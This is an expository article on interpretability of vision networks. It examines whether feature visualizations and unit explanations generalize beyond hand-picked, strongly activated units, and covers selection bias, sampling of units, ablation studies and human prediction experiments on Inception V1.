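# Do interpretability methods explain units in general, or only selected and strongly activated ones?

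## What is an explanation of a unit, and in what ways can it be general?

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple components, called units. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before it and passes a single number on. Training sets the strengths of the connections, and nobody writes down what any one unit is for, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. This work is called interpretability. One of its oldest approaches attaches an explanation to each unit, such as a picture, a few example inputs, or a phrase like "dog fur". Publications tend to show only a few of these explanations, and to build them from the inputs that produce the strongest reactions. This leaves open whether the explanations would look as good for units that nobody chose to show, or for ordinary, weaker reactions.

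*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that outputs one number per input, called its activation, and can have a meaning of its own. The standard example network is GoogLeNet, also known as Inception V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its layers are mostly convolutional, which means that the same small detector runs over every position in the image and produces a grid of numbers, called a channel. The channel's activation is usually the average over the grid. For example, channel 143 in the layer "mixed4a" has high activations on photographs with a lot of dog fur.

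### Feature visualization

How would anyone find out that channel 143 has to do with fur? Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, reasoned that the pattern to which a unit responds most strongly might be a good first approximation to what the unit does. One can look for that pattern in a dataset. They computed it instead, by adjusting an input until the unit's activation was as high as possible while the overall magnitude of the input stayed fixed. They called the technique activation maximization, and the usual name for it today is feature visualization. Later researchers mostly replaced the fixed magnitude with a penalty. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the problem as

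x̂ = arg maxₓ [ a(x) − R(x) ]

where x is an image, a(x) is the unit's activation on it, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and x̂ is the image with the best score. There is no direct way to solve this, so a computer climbs towards a solution. It starts from random noise, calculates for every pixel whether a small change would raise or lower the score (the gradient), moves all the pixels a little in the favourable direction, and repeats:

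xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂a/∂xₜ − ε₂ · ∂R/∂xₜ

The two ε's are step sizes. Training a network works in much the same way, except that it changes the connections instead of the image.

Without the penalty, the optimization produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, trace part of the problem to the steps at which a convolutional network shrinks its image, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they say they do not fully understand it. Methods for reducing the noise are called regularizers. Some penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, which suppresses real edges as well as noise. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after these changes.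 The strongest regularizers restrict the search to images that a separate generator network can produce. These images look the most like photographs, but it is hard to tell how much of the picture came from the unit and how much from the generator. Every feature visualization therefore depends partly on someone's decision about how natural it should look.

The method also works best if a unit's activation has a single peak. Erhan and colleagues ran it from nine random starting points per unit, on networks with three hidden layers that they had trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12-pixel patches of natural scenes. To their surprise, most runs for a given unit arrived at roughly the same pattern. With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, however, the runs no longer converged on one maximum. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because the small images were simple.

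For a network that classifies full photographs, a single picture may therefore give a misleading impression of what a unit responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert add a diversity term. They generate several images for the same unit at once and lower the score when the images are similar in style, which they measure by comparing which channels of the layer are active together in each image. For channel 143, the plain visualization has eyes and downward-curving edges, which alone would suggest that the channel responds to the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse set includes images without eyes and one with upward curves, so fur texture is the better guess. Photographs that activate the channel broadly support this guess, and they include one of a spoon whose colour and texture are close to dog fur. However, pushing the images to differ can add unrelated things to them, such as stray eyes.

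Researchers must still choose which of the resulting images to publish. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies feature visualization to a model that predicts brain responses. For a region known to respond to faces, the clearest face did not come from the run with the highest activation, and the paper recommends picking representative images by eye. This is sensible if the aim is a recognizable picture, but it adds another selection, among the images for a single unit.

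### Natural exemplars and written explanations

The simpler alternative is to run a dataset through the network and keep the real images that activate the unit most. These are called natural exemplars, and researchers often show nine of them. Nguyen and colleagues list four drawbacks: each unit needs a pass over a large image collection, the collection may lack the most informative images, someone has to work out what the top images have in common, and it can be unclear which part of an image matters. For example, a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the bird or the branch made the difference. Feature visualization is less ambiguous, because the optimization put things into the image to raise the activation. But a dataset also lets researchers look at images that activate the unit moderately or hardly at all, while optimization normally produces only images that activate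 it very strongly.

Few people look further down the ranking, and the top of it can mislead. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit whose top nine images all show human faces, but which also responds to a cat's face and a lion's face. Anyone who saw only the nine images would have called it a human-face detector.

A written explanation compresses all of this into a phrase, such as "faces" or "dog fur", supplied by a person or a language model. Phrases are easy to store and search, and writing one requires deciding what the unit is supposed to respond to. They also make it easier to say what counts as a good explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues treat an explanation as a human-readable approximation of the function from an input to the unit's activation. It has to describe both which inputs produce a high activation and which do not. Their toy example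 is a unit that is active on dogs and cats but no other animals. The explanation "animal" is true of every image that activates this unit, so it would get a perfect score on a test that used only those images, even though it wrongly predicts activity on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

Not all evaluations apply that standard to explanations. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which proposes a new form of feature visualization, reports a study of 100 randomly drawn sparse autoencoder latents. These are directions in a network's activations that an auxiliary network learns, and they also count as units. Four human and two AI raters saw four generated images per latent, described what the images had in common and scored their clarity from 1 to 4. A high score means that the images share a visible theme, but the raters never had to use that theme to predict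 the unit's activation on a new photograph.

### Polysemantic units

Some units, called polysemantic, respond strongly to several unrelated things, so no single picture or phrase can capture them. The best-known example is channel 55 of GoogLeNet's layer 4e, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle property that cats and cars share and concluded that there is none. The visualizations show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items. A face unit that responds to both people and lions is a milder case, since one idea covers both. The border between such units and polysemantic ones is not sharp. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* mentions units that react to both satellite dishes and sombreros, which are unrelated as concepts but look rather alike.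 Language models also have polysemantic neurons. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study of a small language model in which neurons seemed to fire on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. An explanation that names one of those patterns can be true and still miss most of what activates the neuron.

### Generality across units, activations and networks

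Whether these methods work in general could be any of three questions, and good evidence on one does little to answer the others.

A method is general across units if it works for units drawn at random from a stated population, such as all the channels in GoogLeNet's middle layers. A method can return a result for every unit without being general in this sense. In a blog post announcing *Feature Visualization* (2017), Google Research said it could visualize what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects. The method does produce an image for every channel, but the images for some channels don't explain much. The article's appendix, which labels a few clear cases in most layers and lets readers browse the rest, describes the images for 5b, the last layer it covers, as mostly "nonsensical collages". It also warns that units reacting to several unrelated concepts begin to appear in layer 4d.

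An explanation of a single unit is general across the activation range if it is built from the unit's strongest activations but also predicts its moderate and weak ones. Some explanations seem to do this. *Zoom In* examines channels that respond to curves, and finds that images which activate them strongly contain curves at the expected angle, while images which activate them moderately contain less perfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle. It does not rule out that some rare other stimulus has a weaker effect on these channels. Weak activations also affect what a network predicts. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis on image networks, finds that masking lower ranges of activation changed a network's predictions about as much as masking the highest range.

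A finding generalizes across networks if it also holds in another network, which may have a different design or be the same design trained again from a different random start. This can happen in two ways, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the same units turn up again. *Zoom In* proposes this when it claims that analogous features form across models and tasks, though it calls the claim speculative. Its best evidence is that curve detectors appeared in every non-trivial vision model examined carefully, which is encouraging for curve detectors but is little evidence about other features. The second, more modest version is that a method can explain about the same share of units in each network, even if the units differ.

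An explanation can be general in one way but not in another, as an invented unit shows. Suppose a channel's activations run from 0 to 10. Every photograph above 9 shows a zebra, those between 4 and 6 show window blinds, pedestrian crossings and striped shirts, and brown horses score about 1. The explanation consists of nine zebra photographs and the caption "zebras". People given this explanation will correctly predict that a zebra at 9.5 activates the channel more than a teapot at 0, but it will lead them to choose a brown horse at 1 over a set of blinds at 5, so it fails in the middle of the range. Changing the caption to "black and white stripes" would fix that, but the explanation still wouldn't cover the channel's neighbours, and a researcher may have passed over two hundred less clear channels before choosing this one. In a retrained copy of the network, several channels might share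 the response to stripes, without any of them responding most strongly to zebras.

The phrase "highly active" is also ambiguous. It can describe a unit that is active on many inputs, or very active on average. Erhan and colleagues found units that a great many patterns activated, and normalized one of their comparisons to remove the effect. The phrase can also describe an input that brings a unit close to its own maximum activation. Oikarinen and colleagues formalize this second sense by ranking the inputs in a dataset by the unit's activation and counting those above a chosen percentile as high. On that definition every unit has highly activating inputs, even one whose activation barely rises above zero. Exemplars and feature visualizations depend on such inputs. To find out whether more active units are easier to explain than less active ones, a study has to test both kinds of unit, not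 just examine the top-ranked images from a single unit.

### Where the doubt came from

The objection that published visualizations might be unrepresentative goes back at least to 2015, when the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte raised it in a review of deep networks as models of biological vision. He argued that researchers had selected the units they showed because these fitted a theoretical bias towards interpretable units, and that such units might be the exception. He also doubted that anyone knew whether they were essential to the network, since combinations of many units could carry the important information.

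Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, take up his question and describe the synthetic images in publications as "hand-picked", a word they attribute to the 2017 article. That article uses the word in a caption for images of random directions (random mixtures of units) that were chosen for interpretability. It does not apply the word to its images of single channels, although the channels it shows are plainly selected examples. Borowski and colleagues also raise the concern that an image of a unit's maximum activation might leave out features that produce only 70% of that maximum.

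They contributed a way to measure the first of these worries. People look at visualizations of a unit and guess which of two photographs activates it more strongly, and their scores for hand-picked units can then be compared with their scores for random ones. The photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activations, and the units came from one network, Inception V1, so the experiment tests generality across units but not across the activation range or other networks.

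## How should units be chosen for an evaluation?

To compare hand-picked units with random ones, Borowski and colleagues had to decide which units to sample from and how to sample them. Every evaluation involves such a decision, and if it is made carelessly, a method that works for only a few units can score highly.

### How selection misleads

Suppose a network has 1,000 units. Each has a true interpretability score, which is the share of correct answers people would give if they used the unit's explanation to predict its activation an unlimited number of times. The true scores average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A real experiment collects only a few answers per unit, which adds random error, also with a standard deviation of 0.05. A researcher measures all 1,000 units and publishes the ten with the highest measured scores.

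The true scores and the random measurement error each have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.071. If the measured scores are normally distributed, the top 1% average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the ten published units appear to average 0.70 + 2.67 × 0.071 ≈ 0.89. True differences and random error contribute equally to the variation, so on average half of that lead over the mean comes from error, and the ten units truly average about 0.79. Measuring them again would reveal this error, but to show that the average unit scores 0.70, the researcher would have to report on units that weren't selected for their scores.

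Some real experiments have larger errors than this example. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected 30 answers per unit. With 30 answers, the measured score of a unit whose true score is 0.70 has a standard deviation of about 0.08 from chance alone. With that much noise, the ten highest-scoring of the 1,000 units would appear to score about 0.96, but their true average would be about 0.77.

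Researchers who pick units because the pictures look clear are doing something similar, except that nobody records how the other units looked. They may also pick units that are very active, or active on only a few inputs, because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that these are easier to explain. Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between how rarely a unit is active and how well people predict it. They also checked whether units whose activation is concentrated in one part of the image are easier to predict, and the correlations ranged only from −0.24 to 0.14 across networks. So selecting units by these properties might not inflate the scores much.

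The way feature visualization images are made can also introduce selection. An essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that while the computer adjusts the pixels, researchers also adjust the regularizers and other settings until the images look intelligible to them. It compares this to analysing a dataset in different ways until a result is statistically significant. Psychologists guard against that by specifying their analysis in advance, but researchers don't customarily do this for feature visualization. The essay concludes that images made this way are exploratory and can't be used to test whether a network's units are interpretable.

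This seems right about the images themselves, but researchers can still test the procedure fairly if they tune it on some units, fix the settings, and then test it on other units by giving participants a task with right and wrong answers. Fixing the settings is hard. Zimmermann and colleagues found that settings tuned for GoogLeNet didn't suit other networks, and that in extreme cases two units in the same layer needed different values, judging by what looked best to the first two authors. They replaced this judgement with a rule that ignores how clear the images look. For each unit, the program runs at least 2,500 steps and stops once the gradients no longer shrink. It also searches for the highest diversity setting at which the images still activate the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset.

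### What one unit says about the others

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe three assumptions that a striking picture of a well-explained unit encourages readers to make: that the picture represents how the unit behaves, that the unit is responsible for a clearly defined part of the task, and that the unit's behaviour represents the network's. Researchers often test none of these assumptions.

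A picture of a unit's ideal input can mislead even about that unit. Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a unit responds to images of random static. An optimizer that searches for the ideal input may return a plain grey square. Grey is the average of all static images, so it activates the unit most if activation depends on how probable an image is as static. But almost no real static looks like a grey square, because nearly all random images with thousands of pixels lie far from the average.

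They also warn that inspecting images by eye leads to cherry-picking, intentional or not, and lets researchers see what they already believe. They advise showing where an example falls in the distribution of the quantity being studied, quantifying claims, and running controlled experiments with people if a method is meant for people. They also ask for stronger hypotheses. Finding some selective units is weak evidence that selective units are important, since such units might exist without mattering. A stronger hypothesis would predict that switching off curve-selective units lowers accuracy on round objects, and lowers it more for the more selective units. It would also include a prediction for the case where information about curves is spread over many units.

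They wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence about single units comes from experiments that one or both of them had run. Other researchers disputed the first of these experiments.

### Do selective units matter more to the network?

Hand-picking units with an obvious meaning could be justified if a network's accuracy depended mostly on those units, because failing to explain the rest would then be a minor problem. Researchers have tested a version of this idea with ablation, which means switching off part of a network and measuring how much worse it performs.

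Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, calculated how selective each unit is for one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. The score ranges from 0 for a unit that is equally active for every class to 1 for a unit that is active for only one. They then clamped units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the error on test images rose in a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet.

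A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage caused by removing it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where less selective units tended to matter more. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or searching for a unit's optimal input, "may be misleading". They added an important limitation, which is that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for features. A unit that detects fur would be active on dozens of dog breeds and on bears, so it would have low class selectivity even though its function is easy to explain.

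Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging accuracy over all classes hides the damage from removing a unit. They trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scenes in 365 classes. They then removed units one at a time and measured the accuracy for each class. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered AlexNet's overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A fall of 23 points in one class out of 365 changes the overall figure by only about 0.06 points, so it is easy to miss. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing any one of more than half of the units caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class. A unit's selectivity still did not predict the drop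 in overall accuracy, but it predicted the largest drop in any one class reasonably well.

The largest of 365 drops is itself selected, so chance alone makes it bigger than a typical drop. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this well by removing random mixtures of units instead of single units and looking for the largest drop in the same way. The drops they found were smaller. They also removed units in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a particular class. Ten such removals lowered accuracy on the class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. Similarly, in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed a unit that responds to cats' eyes from the classifier ResNet-50. The damage fell mainly on the cat classes, but this was a single unit that they chose as an illustration.

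Both findings can be true, as Zhou and colleagues say. Ablating one unit is also a limited test, because if two units do the same job, removing either one may change nothing. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study in which removing single units again showed no benefit from selectivity, while removing many units together suggested a mild one. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), they argue that ablation can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether training had to produce them. So they penalized selectivity during training, and found that networks could do without most of it and sometimes performed better. Timing seems to matter too, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing class-selective units does more damage in the first rounds of training than later.

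A unit's selectivity is therefore a poor guide to its importance. An evaluator can't justify sampling only selective units by assuming that they contribute most to the network's performance. Anyone who favours important units has to say whether they are important for overall accuracy or for particular classes.

### The case for studying a few units closely

Neuroscientists had a similar problem earlier. In lecture slides from 2004, Bruno Olshausen lists five problems with the standard view of V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals. The first is biased sampling, since researchers recorded mostly from neurons with large electrical spikes, neurons with high firing rates, and neurons that were "visually responsive". He and David Field also made this argument in a 2005 article. An electrode next to a group of cells picks up large and frequent spikes most easily, so quiet cells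 can go unnoticed. Experimenters add to the bias when they look for a cell that reacts to a bar of light and move past cells that don't. A theory of V1 based on such recordings could describe the recorded cells well but be wrong about most of the others.

Researchers who study artificial networks can easily read the exact activation of every unit, so any bias in the units they publish comes from their own choices.

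Still, it is reasonable to start with a few units. Olah and colleagues argue in *Zoom In* that many turning points in science came when a new tool let people see the world in finer detail. Microscopes, for example, revealed cells and led to cellular biology. When a tool is new, the aim is to find out what exists, and a biased sample is fine for that. Examining one unit very carefully is enough to show that a network contains a curve detector.

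*Curve Detectors*, a 2020 article, focuses its study of real photographs on a single unit, 3b:379, because some of the experiments required a lot of manual work. It examines the unit's whole distribution of activations, including the negative values that the network afterwards replaces with zero, which show whether a photograph nearly activated the unit or strongly inhibited it. A survey that collects thirty answers per unit can't provide this detail. The article says that its core ideas apply to all the curve detectors in the same layer, which is a modest generalization because these units were already known to be similar. Extending the result to the layer's other channels would be a mistake.

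Researchers can also answer the charge of selection by publishing results for every unit. The website OpenAI Microscope, which opened in 2020, displayed feature visualizations for every unit in the main layers of several vision networks. Readers who doubted a published example could look at the units around it, which is an improvement on a page of favourites. But the site didn't score the explanations, and someone who browses thousands of pictures will probably remember the striking ones. For an evaluation, a complete catalogue is most useful as a list from which to draw units at random.

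### Sampling frames and weights

Statisticians call the list of units that can be sampled a sampling frame, and an evaluation's results apply to the units in its frame. Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine image networks. For most of them, the frame contained the convolutional layers, the normalization layers (which rescale activations), and the outputs of blocks with skip connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past several layers). They left out the first convolutional layers because people can interpret those by looking at the weights. For GoogLeNet, they used only the last layers of each block, to match earlier experiments. For vision transformers, they used only the position-wise feedforward layers. Each decision is sensible, but the frames contain different kinds of layers, which could account for part of any difference between two networks' scores.

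The simplest way to sample from a frame is to give every unit the same chance. But convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers, so those layers supply most of the sample. To avoid this, Zimmermann and colleagues first drew a layer, giving every layer the same chance, and then drew a unit from it. They repeated this until they had 84 units per network.

Sampling uniformly from all units and sampling a layer first, then a unit within it, can give quite different averages. Suppose a network has an early layer of 100 units that score 0.9 on average and a late layer of 900 units that score 0.6. The average over all units is (100 × 0.9 + 900 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 0.63. If the evaluator draws the layer first, each layer supplies about half of the sample, and the average is 0.75. Both averages are valid, but 0.63 is the expected score of a unit picked at random from the whole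 network, while 0.75 gives the two layers equal weight regardless of size. A reader who sees "0.75 on randomly selected units" will probably think that a typical unit scores 0.75.

Anyone who knows the sizes of the layers can convert one figure into the other, by letting each sampled unit count for as many units as it represents. Suppose the sample contains 42 units from each layer. Each early unit represents 100/42 ≈ 2.4 units and each late unit represents 900/42 ≈ 21.4, so the weighted average is

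(42 × 2.4 × 0.9 + 42 × 21.4 × 0.6) / (42 × 2.4 + 42 × 21.4) ≈ 0.63

Reweighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because the result depends mainly on the 42 late units. If scores vary equally within the two layers, the reweighted average of 84 units is about as precise as a plain average of 51 units.

How much it matters whether an evaluation weights by layer or by unit depends on the network. Zimmermann and colleagues found little relationship between depth and interpretability in most of their networks, but a strong one in the two trained on 400 million captioned images, so the weighting should matter most for those two. Their appendix checks the "impact of unit sampling", but only for their comparison of easier and harder versions of the task, where an oversight meant that only 63 of the 80 units were the same in every version. They repeated the analysis with those 63 and reached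 the same conclusion. The check doesn't compare the two weightings.

A third option is a stratified sample, in which the evaluator decides beforehand how many units to take from each layer. In the example, a plain random draw of 84 units would contain about eight early ones, but could easily contain four or thirteen, which would make the average 0.61 or 0.65. Fixed quotas remove this source of variation. The evaluator can also take extra units from a small layer to get a usable result for it, then correct the overall average with the same weights as above. If the layers really differ, a separate score for each layer is more informative than any overall average.

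The evaluator could also weight units by their importance to the network's output, since failing to explain a unit that hardly affects anything seems less serious. Morcos and colleagues found that removing units from early layers did more damage in all three of their networks. If every early unit in the example mattered three times as much as a late one, the weighted average would be (300 × 0.9 + 900 × 0.6) / 1,200 ≈ 0.68. The result depends on how importance is measured, however. The bed unit would count for very little by its effect on overall accuracy and for a lot by its effect on youth hostels. Two units that do the same job might both get a weight near zero, even if removing them together would be disastrous. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights takes less compute to measure, and in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues it predicted both the overall damage and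 the damage to single classes. Because measures of importance can disagree, it makes sense to report an importance-weighted score alongside an unweighted one rather than in place of it.

Testing every unit would remove the need to choose among them. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost around $25,000. A well-funded group could do this for one network, but repeating it for dozens would be expensive.

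### Dead units, duplicates and filters

An evaluation that starts from a complete list of units still has to deal with dead units, which output zero for every image in the dataset. A dead unit's "most activating" photographs are arbitrary, so people can only guess, and it will score about 0.5. If 100 out of 1,000 units are dead and the others average 0.70, including the dead ones lowers the average to 0.68. Leaving them out is reasonable because they have no behaviour to explain, but the evaluator should report how many there were and on how many images they were silent. A unit that never responds to ten thousand photographs might respond to something rare in a million. Dead units can also distort ablation studies. Morcos and colleagues note that dead units have a selectivity of 0 and removing one does no damage, so many of them would make selectivity look like a better predictor of importance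 than it is.

An evaluation can also count the same channel twice. Many convolutional networks use batch normalization, which after training only rescales and shifts each channel. The photographs that activate a channel most before this step will also activate it most afterwards, or least if the scaling is negative. A list of units that includes both kinds of layer therefore contains the same channel twice. This hardly matters in a random sample of 84 units from a large network, because both copies are unlikely to appear. But in a count of all the interpretable units in a network, every success and failure on these channels would appear twice. Curve detectors that respond to different angles are less clear-cut. Whether ten of them count as ten successes or one depends on whether the claim is about units or about the different things a network detects.

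Filters that remove unclear units before scoring can have a much larger effect. SIEVE, a 2026 method by Ji and colleagues, writes phrases for units in a network's second-to-last layer. It first keeps only the units whose 99th-percentile activation over a dataset is more than ten times their median activation. It then clusters the image patches that activate each unit most and matches phrases to each cluster, so that a unit can have several meanings. SIEVE checks each phrase by using an image generator to make new pictures from it. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the dataset does. SIEVE discards phrases with a below-average activation rate, then recalculates the mean for the phrases that remain.

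Discarding phrases with below-average activation rates always raises the average, even though the remaining phrases are unchanged. For example, five phrases with rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 have a mean of 0.6, but the three that remain have a mean of 0.8.

For ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues report a mean activation rate of 86.29% for their method, SIEVE, compared with 57.91% for an older method, CLIP-Dissect. SIEVE's rate falls to 72.87% without its final check, 77.90% without its filter on units, and 81.52% without clustering, which improves the phrases and doesn't discard anything. Without all three, it is 45.57%, lower than CLIP-Dissect's rate. A good deal of SIEVE's advantage therefore seems to come from filtering, and a fair comparison would put the phrases from both methods through the same filters.

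Filtering is sensible if the goal is a set of trustworthy labels. Ji and colleagues filter because some units may be redundant, and a confident phrase for such a unit could mislead people about how the network makes decisions. But the 86% applies only to the phrases that survived, so it needs to be reported with the share of units and phrases that were kept. If a filter keeps 300 units out of 1,000, a high score shows that the method can explain those 300. The score is also partly luck, because a phrase whose pictures happened to activate the unit well is more likely to survive, and the same pictures then count towards the final mean. Scoring the surviving phrases on a second set of generated pictures would remove that luck, though the other 700 units would still have no explanation.

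## Do feature visualizations work as well on random units as on hand-picked ones?

Borowski and colleagues found that people predicted the responses of hand-picked units only slightly better than those of random units in the same experiment, and concluded that selection was a minor issue. Their comparison used nine hand-picked units and a fairly easy task. When some of the same researchers later set a harder task on random units, feature visualizations helped much less.

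### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran their first experiment in a laboratory with ten people who were familiar with convolutional networks. Each trial used one unit of Inception V1. One side of the screen showed nine reference images that activated the unit very strongly, and the other side showed nine that produced very low activations, usually well below zero. Between them were two query photographs, one from each end of the unit's range. The participant clicked on the photograph they thought also activated the unit strongly, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, then rated their confidence from 1 to 3 and saw the right answer.

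The reference images were feature visualizations in one block of trials and natural exemplars in another, and a third block had no reference images. Everyone judged the same 45 units in all three blocks, with different photographs each time.

For each unit, the researchers ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by activation and took the low query from the bottom 20. Because of a small bug in their code, the high query came from places 91 to 110, still within the top 0.25%. They chose extreme photographs to find out how well people could do under the best conditions.

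People chose correctly in 82% of trials with feature visualizations (±4, two standard errors) and in 92% (±2) with natural exemplars, which were only meant as a baseline. Without references, they were correct close to 50% of the time. They were also more confident with natural exemplars than with feature visualizations, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

Borowski and colleagues argue that an explanation should work for natural images, since people mostly want to know how a network treats those. This is their defense of using photographs as queries, which might seem to give natural exemplars an unfair advantage because they are photographs too. They also found that feature visualizations activate units about ten times as strongly as the photographs do, so a visualization may exaggerate what a unit responds to in real images. Stopping the optimization at a natural level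 of activation didn't help, because the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

A second experiment used 80 random units, 20 of which had already appeared in the first. Of the 23 participants, 13 had no background in the subject, and they did about as well as the experts. With nine images of each kind, participants scored 72% using feature visualizations and 91% using natural exemplars. With only one strongly activating image for reference, they scored 64% and 73%.

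### Nine hand-picked units

An Inception layer sends its input through four parallel branches and stacks the results. Three branches have detectors of different sizes, and the fourth first pools neighbouring values. For the first experiment, Borowski and colleagues drew one random unit from each branch of nine layers, 36 in total. They added one hand-picked unit per layer, always from the pooling branch. Most of these came from the clear examples in the appendix to *Feature Visualization*. The appendix had no suitable unit for the last two layers, 5a and 5b, so they chose those two themselves.

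People did slightly better on the hand-picked units with both kinds of reference image, but neither difference was statistically significant. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if selection had no effect, was 0.18 for feature visualizations and 0.59 for natural exemplars. However, the advantage for hand-picked units was significant (p = 0.035) in an appendix analysis that combined the two kinds of image. Borowski and colleagues concluded that there might be a small effect.

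These results do rule out the worst suspicion, that feature visualizations are useless for units nobody picked. Suppose the 82% is an average over all 45 units, and everyone got all nine hand-picked units right. The 36 random units would then still have averaged

(45 × 0.82 − 9) / 36 ≈ 0.78

and the same calculation gives 0.90 for natural exemplars. So hand-picked units can't have been responsible for most of the success. The second experiment, which had no hand-picked units, also came out well above chance.

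It is much less clear that selection makes little difference, partly because the statistical tests treat the participants as the sample. The appendix reports the combined result as F(1,9) = 6.14, where 9 is one less than the number of participants. Such a test estimates whether other people would also do better on these particular hand-picked units. It can't be used to judge whether nine other hand-picked units would beat another set of random ones, because it doesn't account for chance differences in which units were included. Fixing this would require testing more units, however many people took part.

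Borowski and colleagues also don't specify which random units they used for this comparison. If they used all 36, they compared hand-picked units from the pooling branch with random units from all four branches, so a difference between branches could hide an effect of selection or be mistaken for one. If they used only the nine random units from the pooling branch, the comparison was cleaner but very small. Mixing branches may not matter much, since scores were fairly high in every branch.

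The ceiling effect is probably a bigger problem, because people scored 92% overall with natural exemplars, which leaves hardly any room for hand-picked units to do better. There was more room with feature visualizations, but each participant judged only nine hand-picked units per condition, so one extra correct answer raised that person's score by 11 percentage points. A difference of several points could easily go undetected.

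The selection was also weaker than the kind people worry about, where someone illustrating an article can choose the clearest images from thousands of units. The hand-picked units had to include one from every layer, even 5b, where the visualizations are meaningless collages. The best unit in one branch of a poor layer might not be much clearer than a random unit from a good layer.

Participants' opinions of hand-picked units were also mixed, even though experts had chosen these visualizations for their clarity. Before the main trials, participants saw feature visualizations and natural exemplars for three units from the 2017 appendix, and used a slider to rate how intuitive the visualizations were as an explanation of the exemplars. The ratings varied greatly, and the averages were close to neutral.

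The results for single units are noisy because each rests on ten answers per condition. Everyone got the hand-picked unit from layer 5a right with both kinds of reference image. For a random unit in 4d, only four people out of ten chose correctly with feature visualizations, while nine did with natural exemplars. For another random unit, in 5b, the scores were reversed. Borowski and colleagues thought that units were hard when their reference images were very varied, when the common element was tiny (an eye, for example), or when it didn't match any familiar concept. But they were often surprised that people had found the right answer.

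Participants can find the high-activation query by recognizing the low-activation one and ruling it out, without knowing what the unit responds to. Several participants relied heavily on the low-activation references. A high score in this task therefore doesn't mean that people could have described the unit.

### Predicting the effect of hiding part of an image

After comments from reviewers and others, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a task that people can't solve by relying on general resemblance (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021). They reasoned that people who know what activates a unit should be able to predict how its activation changes when part of an image disappears.

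Each trial started with one of the 20 photographs, out of about 600,000, that activated a unit most strongly. A program covered about 16% of the photograph with a plain square, tried every position, and kept the two copies that activated the unit least and most. Participants saw the original, both copies and nine reference images, and had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If a unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, one copy might hide the head and the other a patch of lawn.

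Zimmermann and colleagues explicitly designed the experiment to produce general results. They used 18 random units, one from the pooling branch and one from the 3×3 branch of each of the nine layers. All 18 had been among the random units in the first experiment. They did not sample the other two branches, so strictly speaking the results apply to half of the branches.

Five groups of 50 online participants took part. The first group saw feature visualizations, the second saw natural exemplars, and the third saw a mixture of both. The fourth saw natural exemplars with everything blurred except the patch most important to the unit's activation. The fifth saw no reference images. Participants who saw reference images had to answer every trial in a practice block correctly before they could start.

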